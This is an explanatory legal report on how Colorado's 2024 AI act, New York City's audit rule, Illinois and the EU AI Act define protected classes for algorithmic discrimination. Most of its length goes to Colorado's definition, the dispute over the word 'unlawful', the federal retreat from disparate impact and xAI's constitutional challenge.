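# Which groups AI laws protect: protected-class definitions in Colorado, New York City, Illinois and the EU

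## Protected classes in general law, and four ways an AI law can define them

Employers, lenders and landlords use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, lend to or house. These systems can put some groups at a disadvantage, and several US states, New York City and the European Union have passed laws meant to prevent or at least measure that. Each law must define the groups it covers. Colorado, New York City, Illinois and the EU do this in different ways, but all four started from general anti-discrimination law, meaning the civil rights and equality laws that apply whatever tool a decision-maker uses.

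A protected class is a characteristic, such as race or age, on which a law forbids discrimination. EU lawyers call it a "protected ground". In everyday use the term often means a group of people, such as women or Black applicants, but statutes mostly name the characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids an employer to refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (*42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2*). Everyone has a race and a sex, so a man can bring a claim under Title VII as well as a woman. But federal law on age discrimination in employment protects only people aged 40 or over.

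Legislators use lists because employers and lenders have to choose between people, and most reasons for a choice are lawful. Congress named a few characteristics that employers may not hold against anyone, rather than imposing a general duty to be fair to applicants, and left employers free to decide on other grounds. With a list, employers know in advance what to avoid and courts have a definite rule to apply. But a person rejected for an unlisted characteristic has no claim on that ground, however arbitrary the rejection.

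Title VII, for example, does not list criminal record, but Wisconsin law generally forbids employers to hold an arrest or conviction against an applicant unless the offense substantially relates to the job, as the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Arrest and Conviction Records* explains. A Wisconsin employer can therefore reject an applicant for a cashier's job over a theft conviction, but probably not over a drunk-driving conviction.

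### The federal lists

The United States has several lists of protected classes, which differ because Congress legislated for one field at a time. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal job discrimination statutes, gives the combined list for employment in its guide *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* For credit, the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives the list in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

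| Field | Statute | Protected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin |
| Employment | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 |
| Employment | Americans with Disabilities Act; Rehabilitation Act | Disability |
| Employment | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Genetic information, including family medical history |
| Programs that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Race, color, national origin |
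| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age (of anyone able to sign a contract), income from public assistance |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, familial status (chiefly having children in the household) |

Some of these words cover more than they appear to. The EEOC's list places pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status under "sex". Congress added pregnancy in 1978, and the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The statutes also protect certain conduct. An employer may not punish a worker for filing a discrimination complaint, and a lender may not penalize an applicant for using rights under the consumer credit laws.

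A class can be protected in employment but not in lending. Genetic information is the clearest example, since an employer may not use a family history of cancer against an applicant, but the credit statute does not mention genetic information. The credit statute also omits disability, although other statutes fill part of the gap, such as the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans. Conversely, the credit statute covers marital status and Title VII does not. The length of a list also doesn't show how often each class is the basis for a complaint. Disability accounted for 54.6 percent of the more than 32,000 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, according to a statement from the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, in *NFHA strongly condemns HUD's rollback of rights for disabled residents* (Smith, 2026).

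States and cities may go further than Congress, and many do. Wisconsin's rule on criminal records is one example, and some states also protect workers under 40 from age discrimination, according to the North Carolina Office of State Human Resources' *Types of Discrimination*. State law can also matter for small businesses, because Title VII applies only to employers with at least fifteen employees. A person's protection therefore depends on the place, the size of the business and the kind of decision.

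### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Suppose a warehouse company screens job applications with software. If a manager sets the software to reject women, that is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected class. If the manager instead sets it to reject anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and 60 of every 100 men pass but only 30 of every 100 women, the rule may be unlawful even though nobody intended to exclude women. This is disparate impact, which means a neutral practice burdens a protected class more and lacks sufficient justification. The EU equality directives make much the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

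The Supreme Court first read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about employment tests and education requirements. Congress wrote it into the statute twenty years later, with a three-step test. *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the steps. In the warehouse example, the women would first have to show that the rule on career gaps causes the difference in pass rates. The company would then have to show that the rule is consistent with business necessity, for instance because recent experience prevents accidents. If it did, the women could still win by identifying an alternative, such as a short practical test, that would serve the company equally well and exclude fewer women.

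Unequal results therefore start the inquiry but do not settle it. They matter more when software makes the selection, because an employer has little reason to openly instruct a program to reject women, and an applicant who suspects bias seldom has any other evidence.

Federal law does not protect every listed class against both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act expressly excludes disparate-impact claims, so a worker can bring a claim under it over deliberate use of genetic information but not over a neutral rule that happens to screen out people with a certain gene.

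### The federal retreat from disparate impact

One federal agency after another has stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025 (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). Trump declared it US policy to end this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. He also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, or whether those laws have constitutional defects (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). A state AI law that covers unintended effects could fall under that instruction.

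The Department of Justice (2025) acted on the order on December 10, 2025, by amending its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that governs recipients of federal money. It did not invite public comment first. The department deleted a ban on recipients using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect, so the regulations now forbid only intentional discrimination.

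The department's legal argument rests on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court described Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination. The department reasoned that an agency cannot use regulations to forbid what the statute allows. Its policy argument is that an organization afraid of liability for unequal results will start to consider race in order to even them out, and so commit the discrimination that the Constitution forbids. The department considered the main counterargument, that unequal effects can reveal hidden intent or needless barriers, but judged that the drawbacks of such liability outweighed this benefit. It added that data on outcomes may still help to prove intent.

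This rule may have changed little in practice. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce the deleted provisions since *Sandoval*, and the department described its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". The change had a wider effect because other departments repeated it. The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change, effective June 11, 2026. The Labor Department's version took effect on July 2, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact regulations* reports that the Education Department followed that month.

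In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center, which published that announcement, is helping to represent them. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

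The dispute affects hiring software most directly through employment law. The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases about a month after the executive order, and in June 2026 it adopted a plan that prioritizes enforcement against disparate treatment. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026).

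On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to the department's summary, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. The second step of the test is usually understood to require much more. On this reading, the warehouse company could probably keep its rule on career gaps unless the women proved both that the rule caused the disparity and that a fairer method would work equally well.

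The opinion has some support in case law. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on statistical disparities would raise "serious constitutional questions". But the same decision upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The opinion binds the EEOC but not judges, and no court has adopted it simply because the department issued it. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII because the statute provides for them.

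On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw most of its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, which tell employers how to identify an unequal impact and how to justify a test that has one. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* notes that the withdrawal would not by itself remove liability under Title VII either. Employers would have less official guidance on how to check a screening tool.

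Housing law has changed least. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but the 2015 decision still controls, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The Fair Housing Act covers loans secured by a home, so mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims that credit card issuers may now avoid under federal law. State law is also unaffected. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment and other fields, according to Smith's (2026) *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

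These measures changed how a person may prove discrimination and which agencies will help, but they left every class on the federal lists. Anyone whose only evidence is a pattern in the results is still worse off. The Justice Department's rule kept race, color and national origin, and the credit rule kept marital status and public assistance income. The National Law Review's *DOL Rescinds Affirmative Action Requirements for Registered Apprenticeship Programs* describes a similar separation in a Labor Department rule of November 6, 2026. The rule abolishes apprenticeship programs' affirmative-action duties, including a 7 percent goal for people with disabilities, but still requires sponsors to obey the laws against discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, age, genetic information and disability.

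### Four methods of definition

A legislature that wants to regulate discriminatory AI can write a fresh list of protected classes or rely on an existing one. Four methods have emerged:

- Colorado, in its 2024 act, wrote its own list and ended it with a catch-all clause, words that add every other class protected by existing law; the state repealed the definition in May 2026, before it took effect.
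- New York City borrowed its categories from the EEO-1 report, the federal form on which larger employers report their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity, and uses them in the bias audit, a yearly independent test of automated hiring and promotion tools.
- Illinois placed its AI rule inside a host statute, the state's existing Human Rights Act, and so took over the classes in that act.
- The EU, in its AI Act, refers to a whole body of law, the discrimination that Union law already prohibits, in a duty that will not apply before December 2027.

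The New York City, Illinois and EU definitions are cross-references, which point to another law or document instead of naming the protected groups. Colorado's catch-all clause did the same for groups its list left out. A cross-reference saves legislators from repeating or contradicting older law, and it can keep the AI law current when the older law expands. It also exposes the AI law to decisions that other people make for other reasons. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to abolish the EEO-1 report. New York City's definition refers to that report, but the city's council has no vote on the rule.

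Each law raises three questions: whom the text names, whom it covers without naming them, and what the coverage entitles them to. Title VII, for example, does not name gay and transgender workers but covers them through the word "sex". One law may allow a member of a covered group to sue over an unequal result, while another may give the group only a line in a published table of selection rates.

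## Colorado's 2024 act: a list of its own with a catch-all clause

Colorado enacted a broad law on discriminatory AI in May 2024 but repealed it before any of its duties applied. Legislators first postponed its start from February 1 to June 2026. An AI developer then challenged the act, a court suspended enforcement, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026, according to Mondaq. No court ever interpreted the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, so its meaning has to come from the text, the drafts and general rules for reading statutes.

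All of the act's main duties depended on that definition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision in one of eight fields: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Most deployers would also have had to assess each system every year. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

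Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it, but kept any claim that older laws provided.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under the act, algorithmic discrimination occurs when a company's use of AI leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and puts people at a disadvantage because of a protected class. The words "treatment or impact" correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact.

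Unlike Title VII, the definition contains no business-necessity defense. A good business reason might still excuse an unequal result, depending on what "unlawful" means, but the act does not define the word.

The disfavored party may be "an individual or group of individuals", so one person is enough. Their class may be "actual or perceived". Suppose a landlord's screening model infers from a surname that a Christian applicant is Muslim and lowers her score, and she loses the apartment. She still lost it because of religion, and the landlord could not defend the result by showing that the model was wrong. AI systems are likely to make such mistakes, since many of them rely on guesses about people.

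The act then names twelve classes: race, color, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex, reproductive health, age, disability, genetic information, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. It defines none of them. It sets no minimum age, so on its face it covers a 25-year-old whom a model rejects as too young. "Reproductive health" is the vaguest entry, because everyone has some state of reproductive health. It would presumably cover a woman whose credit score falls after she pays a fertility clinic.

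The list ends with a catch-all clause for any "other classification protected under the laws of this state or federal law". The clause doesn't mention city or county law. Another section of the act mentions "municipal laws", so legislators probably left them out on purpose.

The catch-all clause would probably have followed later changes in state and federal law. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court said that when a statute refers to a general subject, it normally adopts the law on that subject as it stands when a question arises. If Colorado had added a class to its civil rights law in 2027, the AI act would have covered that class without an amendment. The act would also have stopped covering a class missing from its own list once neither state nor federal law protected that class.

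### Three exemptions

The definition excludes three kinds of conduct, although the older civil rights laws still apply to all of them.

A developer or deployer does not commit algorithmic discrimination by using a high-risk system solely to test itself for discrimination or otherwise ensure that it complies with the law. For instance, a lender could run its model on 10,000 old applications and compare the results by race. If the model rejected too many Black applicants in the test, the lender would still be exempt. The exemption would end if the lender used the same scores to decide real applications, because testing would no longer be the sole purpose.

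A company may also use a high-risk system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, a construction firm could use a model to find women with welding certificates and send them its job advertisement. The text covers expanding the pool but probably not choosing among those who apply, such as by giving women extra points at the hiring stage. A firm that did this could also face a claim under Title VII, because the act expressly preserves every right and remedy in other law.

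The third exemption covers private clubs and other establishments that are not in fact open to the public. The act defines these by reference to Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in hotels, restaurants and similar places. Congress exempted private clubs from that ban so they could choose whom to admit. Colorado's exemption is broader because it covers any "act or omission" by such a club. A golf club that used a biased program to hire cooks would apparently be exempt from the AI act, though not from Colorado's ordinary employment discrimination law.

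A company that relies on one of the act's other exemptions, such as those for federally approved systems, has to prove that it qualifies. That rule covers only the exemptions in the same section. The three exclusions are in the definition, so the attorney general would arguably have had to show that they did not apply.

### How the wording changed in 2024

The bill went through the legislature in four weeks. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records its introduction on April 10, Senate passage on May 3, House passage on May 8 and the governor's signature on May 17. Senators changed the surrounding text, but the twelve named classes and the word "unlawful" stayed the same throughout.

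The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. Its catch-all clause covered only classes protected by Colorado law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's amendment, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), added "or federal law" and limited the exemptions for testing and diversity to high-risk systems. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), an intermediate version, kept the phrase "materially increases the risk". The Senate had replaced it with "results in" by its final vote on May 3, and the House kept that wording.

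The reference to federal law added citizenship status as a protected class, which Colorado's own civil rights act does not list. Federal immigration law forbids many employers from rejecting certain lawful workers because of it. The reference mattered less for income from public assistance, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects in lending, because Colorado already protected it in housing as a source of income.

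The change from "increases the risk" to "results in" had a larger effect. Under the bill as introduced, a system could cause algorithmic discrimination before it had harmed anyone. A lender that discovered a flaw likely to produce biased decisions might have had to report it as discrimination that had already happened. Under the enacted wording, the lender would have had to report only an actual unlawful result, but it still had to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks before any harm occurred.

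Senators also reduced the number of fields in which the classes were protected from ten to eight, removing criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services. A member of a listed class could therefore be disadvantaged by a sentencing tool and have no protection under the act.

### Comparison with the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act

The state's main civil rights statute, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, has separate lists of protected classes for employment, housing and public accommodations (businesses and other places that offer goods or services to the public). The AI act applied one list to all eight of its fields. The table compares the AI act's list with each of the civil rights statute's lists as of May 2024.

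| Part of the Anti-Discrimination Act | Classes that both acts name | Named only in the AI act | Reached in the AI act only through the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Age (from 40 in the older act), color, disability, national origin, race, religion, sex | Ethnicity, genetic information, limited English, reproductive health, veteran status | Ancestry, creed, gender expression, gender identity, marital status, sexual orientation |
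| Housing | Color, disability, national origin, race, religion, sex, veteran status | Age, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English, reproductive health | Ancestry, creed, familial status, gender expression, gender identity, marital status, military status, sexual orientation, source of income |
| Public accommodations | Color, disability, national origin, race, sex | Age, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English, religion, reproductive health, veteran status | Ancestry, creed, gender expression, gender identity, marital status, sexual orientation |

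Some of these differences are only in wording. "Creed" covers religion in public accommodations, and "race", "ancestry" and "national origin" cover most of what people mean by ethnicity.

The older act has no separate list of protected classes for schools, clinics, banks or law offices. They fall mainly under public accommodations, so the shortest of the older act's three lists applied in several of the AI act's fields. Home loans fall under housing, and an online lender might dispute that it is a "place" of public accommodation at all.

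Limited English proficiency is the only clearly new class. It appears on none of the three Colorado lists, nor on the main federal lists for employment, credit and housing. Other laws usually protect people with limited English only indirectly, when a decision about language amounts to discrimination by national origin. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses in that state, protects language directly by listing "primary language".

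Reproductive health is only partly new as a protected class in Colorado. The Anti-Discrimination Act does not name it, but the ban on sex discrimination covers pregnancy. Colorado's Reproductive Health Equity Act of 2022 also forbids public bodies, but not private lenders or employers, to discriminate against people for using contraception, continuing a pregnancy or having an abortion. The AI act's term could therefore have mattered to a man whose employer had data showing that his insurer paid for a vasectomy.

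The act's protection of veteran status was new mainly in lending, education and other services. Colorado had already added veteran status to its housing law in 2022, and a 1994 federal law forbids employers to reject people because of military service. Similarly, federal law already protected genetic information in employment and health insurance but not, for example, in lending or housing.

The catch-all clause mattered more for the classes that the list left out. The AI act doesn't name sexual orientation, gender identity or marital status, which are on all three lists of the Anti-Discrimination Act. A court might have read sexual orientation into "sex", as the US Supreme Court did for Title VII in *Bostock*, but Colorado's older act lists the two separately, which suggests that the state's legislators use "sex" more narrowly. The catch-all gave gay, transgender and unmarried applicants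 the same coverage as the named groups regardless of how a court read "sex".

Source of income is a harder case because Colorado protects it in housing but not in employment. An employer's program might, for example, downgrade applicants who have received housing vouchers. The catch-all covers a classification "protected under the laws of this state" and does not require the protection to exist in the same field. Read literally, it would have made source of income a protected class in hiring too. Legislators gave no sign that they wanted this, and the result again depends on what "unlawful" means.

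### The dispute over "unlawful"

The word "unlawful" allows two readings. On the narrow reading, it means unlawful under some other law, such as Title VII or the Anti-Discrimination Act. Naming limited English proficiency then adds no protection, because the attorney general must still find another law that the treatment violates. On the broad reading, the act itself makes any differential treatment of, or impact on, a named class unlawful, so the list creates new protection.

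The choice between the narrow and broad readings also affects familiar classes. A 25-year-old whom a hiring model rejects as too young is protected only on the broad reading, because the age protections in both the state and federal employment statutes start at 40. A veteran who applies for a car loan and a rental applicant whose genetic data reaches a landlord are also protected only on the broad reading.

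The act's wording favors the narrow reading, in which algorithmic discrimination includes only differential treatment or impact that other laws already prohibit. If every differential impact on a named class counted, legislators would not have needed the word "unlawful." No section of the act makes such treatment illegal in itself. The act requires reasonable care, reports and assessments, and a company violates it by neglecting those duties. The catch-all clause also supports the narrow reading, since a reference to any "other" protected classification implies that the twelve named ones already have protection.

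The broad reading also leads to results that legislators are very unlikely to have intended. For example, a publisher that uses AI to test applicants for a job as an English-language copy editor will reject most people with limited English. With "unlawful" removed, this would count as algorithmic discrimination even if the publisher hired people who could do the job, because the test has a differential impact on a named class and the definition has no business-necessity defense.

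The main argument for the broad reading is that courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. Colorado has codified a presumption that the legislature intends an entire statute to be effective. If the attorney general always needed a violation of another law, the legislature could have written only the catch-all clause. It had no reason to add limited English proficiency, a class that almost no other law recognizes, unless it wanted to protect that class.

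Two further points support this side. The legislature placed the AI act in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which the state's courts interpret generously because of its remedial purpose. The AI act also contains a rule for banks that already face equivalent supervision. It requires them to audit their systems for compliance with anti-discrimination laws and, in a separate item, to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination. Listing these separately suggests that algorithmic discrimination means something different from a violation of those laws, but this is weak evidence because an audit and a remedy are different tasks even if both concern the same violation.

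Supporters of the narrow reading can answer the argument from the list by pointing out that legislators often include overlapping terms to be safe. Colorado's list includes "race", "color", "ethnicity" and "national origin", which overlap heavily. The new terms also have some use on the narrow reading. For example, some treatment of people with limited English is already illegal as national-origin discrimination, and naming the group would have prompted companies to check for it.

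Supporters of the broad reading can also explain the word "other". The AI act is itself one of "the laws of this state", so the twelve classes can be protected classifications because the act protects them. This is logically possible, but it makes the definition circular.

Under a middle reading, "unlawful" could refer to the tests in general law, including business necessity, while the list determines the classes to which those tests apply. The publisher could then justify its English test, but a lender could not lower scores for limited English without a good reason. Both the word "unlawful" and the list would have an effect. However, the text nowhere describes this combination, and a court would have had to choose which law's tests to apply.

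The narrow reading probably fits the wording best, while the middle reading probably best explains why legislators wrote a list at all. A court could reasonably have adopted either. The broad reading in its pure form is the least likely, because it makes the word "unlawful" redundant.

Lawyers' summaries of the act for businesses differed on whether differential treatment had to be unlawful to count as algorithmic discrimination. An account in the National Law Review left out "unlawful" and applied the term to any differential treatment based on a listed class. Armstrong Teasdale's *Colorado Passes Legislation to Regulate Use of AI in Consequential Decision Making* (2024) kept the qualification, describing different treatment "in an unlawful manner". A company that relied on the first summary would have prepared for a much wider duty.

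### A lender's model and limited English

Suppose, for example, that an online lender in Denver, which is not a bank, scores car loan applicants with an AI model that uses the spelling and grammar of their written answers. Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the lender approves 70 percent of fluent English speakers and 45 percent of those with limited English.

On the narrow reading, the attorney general must first identify another law that the lender has broken. Both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the public accommodations part of the Anti-Discrimination Act list national origin but not language. The attorney general could argue that the lender used language as a substitute for national origin, but case law gives this argument limited support. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled against a bilingual salesman whose employer had fired him for speaking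 Spanish at work. The judges reasoned that he could have chosen English, but added that for someone who speaks only one language, language might resemble a fixed trait such as skin color.

The attorney general could instead try to prove disparate impact by national origin. If a third of the lender's foreign-born applicants have limited English and the rest are fluent, the approval rate for the whole foreign-born group is about 62 percent. The gap with fluent US-born applicants is then 8 percentage points instead of 25. It is smaller because the model harms only part of the group that the law names, and the fluent members raise the group's approval rate.

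Even a clear gap might not have counted as "unlawful" impact, because the federal credit regulation stopped recognizing disparate impact on July 21, 2026, about three weeks after the AI act was due to start. On the narrow reading, a federal agency could have reduced what the Colorado statute covered by changing its own regulation. The attorney general would have had to rely on state law or argue that the federal statute itself still forbids disparate impact.

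On the broad reading, the case is much simpler because the attorney general would not need to mention national origin. Limited English proficiency is itself a named class, and the model produces a 25-point gap for it. The lender could still defend itself by showing reasonable care. The act presumed such care if the lender had carried out its required assessments, notices and other duties, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

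The middle reading applies the Title VII test to a class that Title VII does not include. The lender could try to show that written English predicts repayment well enough to justify using it. If the lender succeeded, the attorney general could point to an alternative, such as a model that ignores the written answers and predicts repayment equally well.

Once the lender found the gap, it had to decide for itself, without waiting for a court, whether it had discovered algorithmic discrimination, because the 90 days for telling the attorney general had begun. It had to report under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading only if it concluded that it had broken another law, which few companies would readily put in writing. The rejected applicants could not sue under the AI act on any reading, so protection for even a wholly new class would have depended on the attorney general's willingness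 to act.

### Attempts to rewrite the definition

In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the act's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" potentially vague. Their *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024) would have replaced it with a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws, writing the narrow reading into the text. The three business groups presented the change as a way to keep the AI act consistent with existing law.

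Two of the original sponsors, Senator Rodriguez and Representative Titone, took up the idea in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). Their bill would have deleted all twelve classes. A company would have committed algorithmic discrimination only if its use of AI broke an existing local, state or federal anti-discrimination law. The bill gave six examples, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It would have added city ordinances, which the 2024 catch-all omitted, and ended any independent protection for limited English proficiency.

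Commentators treated this as a substantive change. Byte Back (2025), a blog on privacy and technology law, wrote that the amendments would "significantly change" the definition. MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* concluded that the bill would remove the disparate impact standard. That conclusion is too strong, because Title VII and other laws that the bill covered recognize disparate impact, and the standard would have survived wherever those laws provide it. The bill would have removed only a disparate impact rule specific to the AI act, and on the narrow reading the act had no such rule.

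The sponsors' bill doesn't settle what they meant a year earlier. They may have wanted to abandon a broad definition after businesses complained, or to state plainly what they had always intended. Courts also give little weight to later bills that fail. Rodriguez and Titone introduced this one on April 28, 2025, and a Senate committee rejected it on May 5 by postponing it indefinitely, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025).

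A Colorado General Assembly bill in the special session later that year, the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*, would have replaced the whole AI act, including its separate definition, with a declaration that discrimination is illegal in every field that the state's civil rights statutes cover, whatever technology a company uses. Legislators did not pass it, so the 2024 definition, with its twelve classes and its unexplained adjective, stayed in place until the repeal.

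## How Colorado's definition was challenged and removed

When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he wrote in a statement that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). He asked legislators to reconsider. Polis was only partly right about older law, because employers have faced disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, under Title VII since 1971.

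In August 2025 Polis called a special session, partly to fix the act. Senator Rodriguez, one of its original sponsors, introduced a bill to rewrite it, but the interested groups could not agree on how. He then reduced the bill to a delay, moving the act's start date from February to June 30, 2026 (Colorado Politics, *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room*, 2025).

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. He singled out Colorado's act, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order omitted the word "unlawful" when quoting the act's definition, which covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact." The act may therefore have required companies to prevent only what civil rights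 law already prohibited.

The administration also set up an AI Litigation Task Force under the order, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The act stayed in place because a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called the act "really problematic" but said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld federal money from the state because of the act.

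### The lawsuit and the stay

xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims. Two concern interstate commerce and depend little on how the act defined discrimination. The other four, on free speech, vagueness and equal protection, attack the definition or the duties that legislators built on it.

The United States joined the case on April 24, and Colorado did not object. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to intervene in any equal protection case that the US Attorney General certifies as important, so the judge had to let it join. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

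The parties then asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might still replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order, which appears in the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from opening an investigation or bringing an enforcement action until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. Even after that date, companies appear to be safe from enforcement over anything they did before it. The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

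Chung cited cost and convenience and did not discuss whether the act was constitutional. By mid-November, Colorado had not answered the complaint, xAI had not yet requested the injunction, and no court had ruled on the merits. Colorado's best replies therefore have to come from the act's text and earlier cases.

### Vagueness

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials have so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. The definition covered a person's "actual or perceived" membership in a class, and xAI asked whose perception counted, the affected person's or the AI system's. It also asked how far back the "historical discrimination" in the diversity exemption went, and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. xAI added that the attorney general would both write and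 enforce the rules, so he could use unclear terms against political opponents.

Existing law answers some of these questions. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a worker can have a claim if the employer wrongly regards them as disabled, so the decision-maker's perception is the one that counts. Juries routinely apply "reasonable care", another term that xAI called uncertain, in traffic accident cases. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means. But it added that laws interfering with speech must be clearer, so the vagueness claim depends partly on the free speech claim.

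xAI's vagueness claim did not address the meaning of "unlawful", the hardest word in the definition. Elsewhere in the complaint, xAI assumed a broad meaning and wrote that the act targeted "raw statistical imbalances". Addressing the word would have made the vagueness claim stronger but weakened the rest of the case, because on the narrow reading the act required developers to prevent only what older law already prohibited.

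### Compelled speech

xAI based its free speech argument on the premise that building an AI model is a form of expression. It wrote that it designs Grok to seek the truth, that other developers pursue other values, and that these choices deserve the protection the Supreme Court has given to video games and social media feeds. It argued that a developer could reduce algorithmic discrimination only by changing the training data, the model or its instructions, so xAI would have to change what Grok says. One example it gave, from research on gender bias, is adding "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contain "he worked as an engineer".

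The company also argued that the act singled out speech by subject and viewpoint. It said developers would have had to take care over Grok's output on job applicants but not on protein folding, and that the diversity exemption would have spared results the state favored. A state that regulates speech in this way must show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means. xAI argued that Colorado could instead enforce its existing civil rights laws. In a separate claim, the company objected to having to publish statements on how it managed the risk of discrimination.

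Colorado could answer that the act regulated decisions about people. If a lender uses a model's score to refuse a loan, a ban on lending discrimination applies to the refusal, even though the score is information. The Supreme Court gave a similar example in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), saying that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

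The developer's duty also covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a developer could restrict those uses by contract instead of retraining the model. xAI's terms for ordinary customers already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing. Its business terms don't expressly prohibit them, and xAI would probably have lost customers by adding a ban.

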